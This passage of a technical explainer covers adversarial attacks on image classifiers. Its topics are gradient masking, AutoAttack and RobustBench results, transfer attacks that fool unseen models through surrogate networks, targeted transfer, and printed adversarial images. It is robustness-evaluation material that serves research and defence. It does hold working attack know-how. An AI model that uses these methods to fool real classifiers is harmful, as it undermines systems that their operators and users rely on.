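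*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, shows a sample run in which the model classified 46 of 50 images correctly. An attack succeeded on 19 of those 46 (41%), leaving a robust accuracy of 54%, or 27 of the 50 images. A different attack succeeded on one of the remaining 27, which lowered robust accuracy to 52%.

### Why a search can fail on a vulnerable model

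An attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. One common cause is *gradient masking*, in which the model's gradients do not lead the attacker to those examples. The others come from how the attacker sets up the search.

| Cause | Symptom | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vanishing or masked gradient | Many gradient values are exactly zero, or a one-step, random or transferred attack beats the iterative one | Change the loss, and add attacks that do not need the model's gradients |
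| Badly chosen step size | The result changes a lot with the step size | Try several sizes, or shrink the step during the run |
| Too few iterations | The loss is still rising when the run stops | Continue until it levels off |
| One start only | New starts succeed on images where the first one failed | Use several starts and keep the best result for each image |
| Unsuitable loss | A different loss succeeds on many more images | Use a loss based on differences between scores |

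A gradient can vanish without any change in the model's predictions. Multiplying every weight of the three-pixel cat-and-dog classifier by 1,000 does not change its prediction on any image, but it widens the gap between the two scores on the starting image from 0.5 to 500. The probability of "dog" falls to about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. Every term of the cross-entropy gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so FGSM, BIM and PGD all leave the image unchanged.

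In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that almost every value in the input gradient of a published CIFAR-10 defence was zero, and that PGD had little effect on it. Dividing the scores by a constant before the softmax made the same attack far more effective.

Gradients can also be large and still mislead. Take a classifier with one input $x$ and the margin

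$$m = 0.5 - 0.7x - 0.1\sin(20x)$$

with the angle in radians. The attack starts at 0 with a budget of 1. The margin falls to −0.29 at $x = 1$, with small ripples on the way. FGSM jumps straight there and causes an error. BIM with steps of 0.05 moves to 0.05 and then to 0.1, where the ripple slopes the other way, so it turns back. It then alternates between those two points, where the margins are 0.38 and 0.34, and never causes an error.

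An iterative attack with enough steps can reach any point that a single-step attack can reach, so if the single-step attack does better, the iterative search has gone wrong.

Another check is to raise the budget. With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class, so a working attack should succeed on every image. On the rippled classifier, BIM stays trapped at any budget. Cinà and colleagues treat a success rate below 100% without a budget as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the maximum-change version of the Carlini and Wagner attack reached only 86.2%, probably because the benchmark's limit on passes stopped it early.

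A long run doesn't guarantee a strong attack either. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on four robust networks, with step sizes from twice the perturbation budget down to a hundredth of it. The loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, below what a better search could reach. With very small steps it rose for longer but did not end up higher. A flat loss curve therefore rules out too few iterations as the cause of a weak attack, but not other causes.

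### The defences that fell in 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The broken defences included ones that transformed the image before classifying it, made random changes to the image or the network, or used a generative model to clean the image first.

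When a defence included a step with no useful gradient, the attackers ran that step normally on the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. When a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, which they called expectation over transformation. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made during training, withstood the attacks. Two years later, Croce and Hein described it as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

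*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to use several kinds of attack, check that each has converged, and design *adaptive* attacks, which target the particular defence. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow these guidelines could overestimate robustness. They wanted a test that needed no manual tuning.

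### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's *Auto-PGD* (APGD) replaces PGD's fixed step size with one that it adjusts based on how the search is going. The user sets only the number of iterations. With 100 iterations, it works as follows.

1. Begin with a step of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole allowed region.
2. Take projected gradient steps with some momentum, and remember the point with the highest loss so far.
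3. Stop to check progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. At each check, halve the step if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the last check left the step unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since.
5. After halving, go back to the point with the highest loss and continue from there.

The long first stage explores the allowed region with large steps, and the later stages refine the best point. If the step halves at each of the first seven checks, it ends at 1/64 of the budget. Halving also breaks the cycles that can trap attacks with a fixed step.

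Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. Carlini and Wagner's difference between scores avoids the softmax, but its size still depends on the scale of the scores. The *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) divides that scale out:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the true class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 8 and the next two score 6 and 3, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not change the loss. The loss becomes positive only when another class scores higher than the true one.

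APGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the networks where it lost had masked gradients, and constant steps of twice the budget worked best on those. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.84% under the most consistent version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered robust accuracy to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule on these networks.

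### AutoAttack

*AutoAttack* combines four attacks with fixed settings, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it:

- APGD with cross-entropy, from a single start.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the boundary with each of those nine classes.
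- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It sees the model's scores but uses no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that used no randomness. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, which had originally been evaluated using PGD with 180 restarts, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points.

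The table compares Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with defences that groups led by Atzmon, Xiao and Pang published in 2019 and 2020. All figures except those in the first column are robust accuracies, in per cent.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
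| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

The three gradient attacks gave nearly the same results on Mądry and colleagues' network, and random search did worse, as expected when gradients are informative. Pang's network would have seemed almost immune to an evaluator who used only cross-entropy, although every image had an adversarial example within the budget. FAB found no adversarial examples on Xiao's network, and random search beat every gradient attack, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

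For defences that use randomness, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 passes. One such classifier's robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%.

"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" recommends AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Because AutoAttack's settings are fixed and public, a researcher can tune a defence against it, perhaps without meaning to. A defence that passes might still be broken by an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence.

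### What AttackBench found

A standard attack can still fail because of the software that implements it. In AttackBench, introduced in the previous section, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, some undefended and some robust. The implementations came from six libraries and the attack inventors' own code.

On CIFAR-10, two versions of APGD scored higher than BIM for the maximum-change norm, at 97.6% and 97.5%. No attack scored 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several.

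Some implementations of the same algorithm also did very badly. On ImageNet, one library's APGD, which used the DLR loss by default, scored 97%, while the original code, which used cross-entropy, scored 39.1%. In a CIFAR-10 test with the Manhattan distance, a different library's APGD scored about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original. That library made five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the search could try smaller perturbation budgets, even though restarts usually strengthen an attack.

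Cinà and colleagues also note that many implementations return the last image they reach, which is not necessarily the best one. AttackBench keeps the best image from the whole run, so its figures may be better than those a user of the same software would get.

### Current robust accuracy

Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard test. To keep the test reliable, they accept only models that generally have non-zero input gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying. In their view, defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They also welcome adaptive attacks, and they aim to report each model's robust accuracy under the strongest known evaluation.

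The highest robust accuracy listed for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 is 73.71%, from a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues. For ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, it is 59.68%, from a network trained with a method called MIMIR. Ordinarily trained networks score 0.00% in both tables. Without an attack, the two leading networks classify 93.68% and 78.62% of images correctly, so the attacks succeed on about 21% and 24% of those images.

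These tables come from a code repository that was last changed on 31 March 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The CIFAR-10 ranking seems to have changed little since. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the leaderboard as it stood a month later and counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models for this budget, none published after 2024.

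Bunzel nevertheless names a different network, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists it second, at 73.10%. A stronger evaluation probably lowered the AutoAttack figure, since RobustBench uses the best known result.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

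### A test case: classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* that training classifiers with reinforcement learning makes them much harder to attack. In their method, the classifier guesses a class, partly at random, and training makes that guess more likely if it was correct. They compared this with ordinary supervised training, with and without adversarial training, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

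The main attack was PGD with a Euclidean budget of 7.0, 250 iterations and steps of 0.3. On a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 5.00% after supervised training and 55.77% after reinforcement learning. Without an attack, accuracy was 90.74% and 88.50%, respectively.

The gradients behaved much as they did on the rippled classifier. Zou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It was about 0.8 for the supervised network. For the reinforcement-learning network it was about −0.2, so the attack kept partly undoing its own progress.

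They also ran AutoAttack and its gradient-free component, Square Attack, and transferred adversarial examples between networks. The reinforcement-learning network's advantage over the supervised one mostly disappeared. Its accuracy was 55.77% under PGD on its own gradients but only 8.29% on adversarial examples made on the supervised network. After APGD with cross-entropy, the first part of AutoAttack, accuracy was 16.71% for the reinforcement-learning network and 15.42% for the supervised one. They give the AutoAttack budget as 7.0 without clearly stating the norm, so the AutoAttack figures may not be directly comparable with the PGD results.

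A more direct check compares two of their PGD tests. PGD that could change each pixel value by at most 16/255 left the reinforcement-learning network with 4.18% accuracy, while PGD limited to a Euclidean distance of 3.5 left it with 65.52%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by at most 16/255 gives a Euclidean distance of at most 3.48. Every adversarial example found in the first test was therefore also within the limit of the second. If both tests used the same images, Euclidean PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 61% of them.

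Masking is therefore not ruled out, and it explains most of the main result. Zou and colleagues largely accept this. They write that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them, and argue that this still helps because many attackers rely on standard PGD. That protection is weak because an attacker can get around it by switching to signed steps or using adversarial examples made for a supervised network.

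The combination of reinforcement learning and adversarial training has better support. On CIFAR-10 it kept 32.41% accuracy in the last column of the AutoAttack results, compared with 19.55% for supervised adversarial training. The gap was about one percentage point on the other two datasets. Reinforcement learning also used 2,000 passes through the training data, compared with 100 for supervised learning, so longer training may account for part of the gain. Zou and colleagues don't report a test with an unlimited budget, and they leave attacks designed for these networks to future work.

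## Fooling a model whose gradients are not available

An attacker who cannot see a model's gradients can use another model's instead. Zou and colleagues did this when they tested their network on examples made for an ordinary network. Researchers call the model that supplies the gradients the *surrogate* and the model under attack the *victim*.

1. Choose a surrogate that does the same task as the victim, such as a public ImageNet network.
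2. Run a white-box attack on the surrogate.
3. Save the result as an ordinary image file. Wang and colleagues recommend this because several studies tested fractional pixel values that an image file cannot hold.
4. Give the file to the victim. The attacker needs no access to the victim before this.

Their February 2026 benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and, for most attacks, ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with the budget of 16/255 and the ten steps described earlier. The victims are three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defended models. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

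BIM fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of the images and FGSM on only 49.2%, but FGSM transferred better to other models. It fooled VGG-16 on 54.6% of the images and ViT on 11.9%, compared with 36.5% and 7.5% for BIM. FGSM even fooled VGG-16 more often than the surrogate whose gradient it used. The benchmark's printed averages, 27.7% for BIM and 30.3% for FGSM, understate FGSM's advantage in transfer because they include the surrogate. Over the 12 victims alone, BIM averages 21.7% and FGSM 28.7%.

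### Errors that the attack did not cause

Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, even if the attacked model had also misclassified the original, and they don't report error rates on the unaltered images. This matters most for the defended models.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, developed the adversarial training used for the benchmark's adversarially trained model. They trained on one-step attacks from random starting points, and one of their ImageNet classifiers kept 43% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 2/255. Against the benchmark's model, BIM has a success rate of 39.7% and FGSM 40.0%. All untargeted attacks have success rates of at least 38.4%, while almost all targeted attacks have rates of 0.3% or less.

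The most likely explanation is that this model misclassifies nearly 40% of the photographs without any attack. Its confidence on those images may instead be so low that any small change causes an error, and only testing it on the originals would show which explanation is right. If the model does misclassify 38% of the originals, then an attack with a reported success rate of 47.6% has changed the answer on only about 15% of the images that the model had classified correctly.

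Randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image, has a similar floor of about 26%. ViT's floor is at most about 7.5%, the rate under BIM, so BIM's few successes on ViT may also be mostly ordinary errors. The same errors count for every attack on a given model, so they don't change the ranking of attacks on it, but they make weak attacks look stronger than they are.

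### Why the stronger attack transfers worse

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported the same reversal a decade earlier in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They used one Inception v3 network to make adversarial versions of 1,000 images, with a budget of 16, and tested them on several other networks. The table gives the results for a second Inception v3 network, trained from a different random start.

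| Attack | Errors on the surrogate | Successful examples that also fool the second copy | Errors on the second copy, all images | Second copy's top-5 errors, all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% | 28% |
| BIM | 78% | 46% | 51% | 17% |
| Least-likely-class | 100% | 13% | 32% | 12% |

FGSM has a clear lead if the attacker first discards the examples that fail on the surrogate. When all images are included, the lead almost disappears for top-1 errors but remains for top-5 errors. Discarding failures probably exaggerates the lead, because the images on which a single crude step works are likely to be difficult for any network. The least-likely-class method almost never fails on the surrogate, but its examples barely transfer. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of unaltered images, so this attack added only about ten percentage points to the second copy's error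 rate.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the surrogate. The two-input classifier on which FGSM failed shows how this can happen. Suppose that classifier is the surrogate, and the victim has the same margin without the product term, $0.5 - x_1 - 0.6\,x_2$. From (0, 0), FGSM moves to (1, 1). The surrogate is still right there, with a margin of 0.9, but the victim is wrong, with a margin of −1.1. BIM also fools the victim for a while. After five steps it reaches (1, −0.2), where the victim's margin is −0.38. Every later step lowers the surrogate's margin and raises the victim's. When BIM stops at (1, −1), the surrogate's margin is −1.9 and the victim's is 0.1, so the victim is right again.

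BIM overfits here because it exploits the product term, which only the surrogate has. The product term creates an *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of changing several inputs together exceeds the sum of their separate effects. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) proves that multi-step attacks produce changes with larger interactions than a single step of the same total length, and connects this with earlier evidence that multi-step attacks transfer less well. The proof models a multi-step attack as infinitely many tiny steps, so it describes BIM's clipped, signed steps only loosely.

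Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks were best for fooling unseen models, and that networks had some indirect protection because examples from iterative attacks transferred poorly. That protection did not last, because researchers soon found ways to make iterative attacks less specific to the surrogate model without weakening them.

### Momentum and averaged gradients

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total of past ones:

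$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier total the attack keeps. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one steep point from dominating the total. On the two-input classifier with $\mu = 1$, the attack still raises $x_2$ on its third step, while BIM has already begun to lower it. Dong and colleagues argue that momentum steadies the direction and helps the search get past poor local maxima. They used the method to win the targeted and untargeted attack tracks of a 2017 competition.

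*Variance tuning*, a 2021 method, also uses gradients from points around the current image. It adds a correction $V$, the difference between the average gradient over a neighbourhood and the gradient at $x_t$ itself:

$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla_{x'} J(x', y)\big] - \nabla_x J(x_t, y)$$

Wang and colleagues' version of the attack adds $V(x_t)$ to the gradient at $x_t$ before normalising, which cancels the gradient at $x_t$ and leaves the neighbourhood average. Following that average amounts to climbing a smoothed version of the loss, in which narrow peaks specific to the surrogate have little effect.

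The table shows the benchmark's success rates, in per cent, for momentum, variance tuning and several attacks described below. The last column gives the average over the 12 victims, excluding the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | Mean of 12 victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 | 28.7 |
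| BIM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 21.7 |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 33.1 |
| Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 41.9 | 48.8 |
| Diverse inputs (DIM) | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 45.6 |
| Gradient-norm penalty (PGN) | 98.7 | 88.7 | 50.1 | 73.6 | 49.0 | 68.2 |
| Learned transformations (L2T) | 99.5 | 95.1 | 63.2 | 86.4 | 48.6 | 74.5 |
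| Maximin expected flatness (MEF) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 75.7 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 | 90.4 |

All the iterative attacks fool the surrogate almost every time, so their results on the surrogate don't predict how well they transfer to other models. Wang and colleagues caution against ranking different kinds of attack, since an attacker can combine them and several already include momentum.

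### Changing the image before taking the gradient

The *diverse inputs method* (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image at every step before computing the gradient. The attack still updates the original-sized image, but the change has to work on many slightly different versions of it. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes this as preventing overfitting to the surrogate, much as varied training images help a classifier to generalise.

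Later attacks use other transformations. One averages gradients over darker copies of the image, another mixes in a little of an image from another class, and a third cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. L2T learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step.

The best transformation depends on the model being attacked. TIM smooths the gradient to imitate attacking many shifted copies of the image. It raised the success rate of the plain momentum attack from 13.3% to 32.3% on DiffPure, a defence that cleans the image with a diffusion model before classifying it. On PiT, an undefended network, it lowered the rate from 22.5% to 16.5%, so tests on undefended networks alone would not have shown the benefit.

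OPS, the most successful attack in the benchmark, combines random transformations with random noise. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats a transformation followed by the surrogate as a new, slightly different model. On this view, sampling many transformations and noise patterns can substitute for attacking many models, and it takes less computation.

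1. Compute the gradient on the current image.
2. Draw $N_e$ random noise patterns of various sizes. For each one, add it to the image and apply $N_p$ randomly chosen transformations, or chains of transformations, one at a time.
3. Compute the gradient for each result and average all the gradients, including the one for the current image.
4. Take a signed step with momentum.

Guo and colleagues justify this with a measure of distance between models. By this measure, the victim must be close to the surrogate because both have a low average loss. The argument is weak because two networks can have the same average loss but make errors on entirely different images, and the measure would still put the distance between them at zero. The results are much better evidence for OPS than the theory is.

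These results take a lot of computation, though. Each step requires $N_pN_e + 1$ backward passes, so ten steps with 30 noise patterns and 30 transformations require 9,010, compared with ten for BIM. Wang and colleagues give every untargeted attack the same number of steps but not the same number of passes, and recommend that future studies report how much computation is used. Some of the progress in the table therefore comes from using more computation on each image.

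### Looking for flat maxima

If the victim's loss surface is a slightly shifted or distorted version of the surrogate's, an adversarial example on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may have a low loss on the victim. An example on a broad plateau is more likely to keep a high loss. Several attacks therefore search for points where the loss is high and changes little nearby.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduces PGN, which subtracts a penalty for steepness from the loss:

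$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\; J(x', y) - \lambda\, \|\nabla_{x'} J(x', y)\|_2$$

$x'$ is a point close to the adversarial image $x_{\text{adv}}$, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. Computing the gradient of this penalty exactly would require second derivatives of the loss, so PGN estimates their effect from the difference between gradients at two nearby points.

Another approach is to protect the attack against the worst nearby point. An earlier method, RAP, searches around the current image for the small change $n$ that lowers the loss the most, then raises the loss at that point:

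$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} J(x_{\text{adv}} + n,\, y)$$

MEF also solves an outer maximization with an inner minimization, but it approximates the worst neighbourhoods by sampling and saves time by reusing gradients between the two levels. Its success rate averages 75.7% across the victim models, compared with 49.8% for RAP, and is the highest among attacks that change only how they compute and use the gradient.

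### Using several surrogates

An attacker with several surrogates can look for a change that fools all of them, since such a change is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one. The attack can average the networks' probabilities, their scores before the softmax, or their losses, and then backpropagate through all the networks. Dong and colleagues combined an ensemble with momentum and found that even adversarially trained models were vulnerable to the resulting examples. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) cites the finding that multi-step examples transfer poorly, but reports that they transfer rather easily when the attack runs on an ensemble.

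The benchmark's ensemble tests used all four convolutional networks as surrogates. Momentum with ResNet-50 alone averages 27.7% on the other nine models, and a plain ensemble averages 52.2%. The best ensemble attack, MBA, samples many slightly different versions of the surrogates' weights and reaches 63.0%. MEF and OPS do better on the same nine models with only ResNet-50, at 69.7% and 87.7%, so using several surrogates helps but is not essential.

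Wang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that attacks which adjust each surrogate's weight or regularise the gradients outperform plain averaging. Of the four attacks they cite, one beats plain averaging by 0.3 percentage points on the printed mean, and the other three fall short by 0.6 to 7.1 points.

### Newer attacks and older baselines

Newer attacks are often no better than older ones. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark from 2022 or later, nine have a lower average than variance tuning, from 2021. AI-FGTM (2022) averages 36.3%, below even the plain momentum attack at 38.3%, and AdaMSI-FGM (2024) averages 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for variance tuning. Among attacks that transform the input, DEM, a 2020 method that simply averages gradients over several resized copies of the image, scores higher than seven of the 15 that followed it.

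Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons. Some papers left out strong existing attacks, and some tested a new transformation against attacks that use no transformations, which usually do worse. A claim to have the best attack therefore depends heavily on which attacks it was compared with. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports that adapting the size of each pixel's step improves existing momentum attacks, and describes one of its combinations as the most transferable optimisation-based attack so far. The eight attacks it names as starting points include PGN but not MEF, which scores seven percentage points higher in the benchmark.

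Researchers are still trying to reduce overfitting. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) argues that most existing attacks, including ensembles, follow a single gradient path over the whole image and get stuck in local optima. It instead builds its search from changes to local areas.

### Why separately trained networks make the same errors

These methods improve transfer without explaining why it happens. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that raises one network's loss tends to raise another's. This fits FGSM's advantage over BIM, because FGSM relies entirely on the straight-line approximation. It explains less well why the best attacks, which recompute the gradient many times, fool ViT on 68% to 91% of images, compared with 12% for FGSM.

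Another explanation collected by Freiesleben is that networks learn the same predictive patterns from the data, including some that people don't use. An attack that adds the pattern of another class should then lead different networks to the same wrong answer. Targeted attacks can do this, as the results below show. DRA, which first retrains the surrogate so that its input gradients follow the way real images of each class vary, also fits this explanation. It averages 85.8% over the 12 victims, second only to OPS, and is the most successful attack on the adversarially trained model and on randomised smoothing. But networks with similar weights would also tend to give the same wrong answer, so these results do not clearly favour shared patterns over shared linear behaviour.

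Flatness is a property of the surrogate's loss, so it explains transfer only if the victim's loss has a similar shape. *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, by Tao, Peng and Wang, describes the correlation between flatness and transfer as strong. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced MEF, acknowledges that the theoretical basis for this correlation has been little studied.

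The benchmark also gives a reason to doubt that flatness alone is responsible. GNP and PGN both penalise steep gradients, but GNP averages 38.9% over the victims and PGN 68.2%. Part of the improvement may come from averaging gradients over nearby points, which variance tuning does without explicitly aiming for flatness. The evidence for interactions is no stronger, since an attack that directly penalises them did about as well as plain momentum.

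### Aiming for a chosen class on an unseen model

Targeted attacks are harder to transfer, because the victim model has to make one particular error. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on the 2017 competition, describes an untargeted attack that fooled many undefended public networks at rates close to or above 90%. The team behind that attack concluded that its targeted attack did not transfer well.

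Wang and colleagues allow targeted attacks 300 steps. A plain ensemble of the four convolutional networks fools the four transformers on 32% to 68% of images when any error counts, but it produces the chosen class on less than 1%. L2T does much better with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, making Visformer predict the chosen class on 93.6% of images, Swin on 84.3% and ViT on 41.5%.

The benchmark's text names Everywhere, which spreads the attack over many regions of the image, as the best of the targeted attacks that transform the input. However, Everywhere averages 54.0% over the seven undefended victim models, while L2T averages 77.6%, even though L2T was not designed for targeted attacks. *S4ST* (2024) likewise finds that simple scaling of the image can rival much more complex targeted methods.

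Most defences resist targeted attacks far better than untargeted ones. L2T succeeds on 86.8% of images against HGD, a defence that removes noise before classifying, but on no more than 2.9% against any of the other four. OPS is an exception, with a reported targeted success rate that is higher on the adversarially trained model (45.2%), where almost every other attack scores close to zero, than on the undefended VGG-16 (19.7%). These figures would make more sense if the OPS results for defended models counted every misclassification instead of only those into the chosen class.

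Transfer attacks also work on models that take both images and text. In their review, Wang and colleagues attribute this to a shared embedding space, which comes from training the models to give matching images and captions similar codes. They report success rates only for image classifiers that sort pictures into the same ImageNet classes. They describe transfer to a different task and a different kind of data as the hardest case.

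## Attacks that survive printing and photographing

All the attacks described so far give the classifier an exact digital image. An attacker who can only change something in front of a camera has much less control, because the printer, the light and the viewing angle all alter the pixels that reach the classifier.

### The 2016 photo experiment

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still worked after being printed and photographed. They did not adapt the attacks to the camera. They printed clean and adversarial versions of each image on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, then photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight on. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let a program correct the perspective and crop every image to its original size. They discarded any photo in which the program could not find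 a code, which usually removed 3% to 6% of the images. Inception v3, the network that had supplied the gradients, then classified the crops.

Kurakin and colleagues used 102 images for each combination of attack and budget. They drew the images at random in one case and prefiltered them in the other. Prefiltering kept only images that the network classified correctly when clean and misclassified after the attack, with a probability of at least 0.8 on the wrong answer and the true class outside its top five predictions. The prefiltered case represents an attacker who can choose the image and check the digital version before printing it.

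They measured the damage with the *destruction rate*, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again after a transformation $T$. With $C(X)$ equal to 1 if the network assigns image $X$ to its true class and 0 otherwise, it is

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(X^k)\,\big(1 - C(X^k_{\text{adv}})\big)\,C\big(T(X^k_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\sum_k C(X^k)\,\big(1 - C(X^k_{\text{adv}})\big)}$$

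The denominator is the number of images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, and the numerator is the number of those that it got right again after the transformation. The table gives the results as percentages for a budget of 16.

| Attack | Destruction rate, random | Destruction rate, prefiltered | Accuracy on clean photos, random | Accuracy on adversarial photos, random | Accuracy on clean photos, prefiltered |
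| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 12.5 | 5.1 | 79.8 | 36.4 | 81.8 |
| BIM | 40.4 | 60.0 | 72.9 | 49.0 | 93.3 |
| Least-likely-class | 72.2 | 87.5 | 71.1 | 60.0 | 95.8 |

The least-likely-class method was the strongest attack on the digital files but the weakest on the photos. In the random case, the network also misclassified 20% to 29% of the clean photos, so this method lowered accuracy by only about 11 percentage points more than photographing alone, compared with 43 points for FGSM.

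The destruction rate doesn't show this, because it requires the classifier to be right about the clean file but not about a clean photo of it. If the camera alone would have caused an error, the attack still counts as having survived. The classifier's accuracy on FGSM images was almost the same before and after photographing (36.3% and 36.4%), even though photographing undid an eighth of the attack's successes, so the camera must have caused about as many new errors as it removed. The samples are also small, at roughly 50 images each for the random-case FGSM and BIM rates.

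Attacks with smaller budgets survived less often. In the random case, at a budget of 2, photographing destroyed 61.1% of FGSM's successes, 71.7% of BIM's and 82.1% of the least-likely-class method's.

Prefiltering made the iterative attacks less durable, even though it should have helped the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that these attacks reach very high confidence by adapting many pixels to one another in subtle ways, which printing and photographing then disturb. FGSM takes a single step, so it cannot tune pixels this way. Its confident successes may come from images that the network barely classifies correctly. The network misclassified 18% of the clean photos in FGSM's prefiltered set, compared with 7% for BIM's and 4% for the least-likely-class method's. Such borderline images probably explain part of FGSM's low destruction rate of 5.1%.

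### Why fine changes disappear

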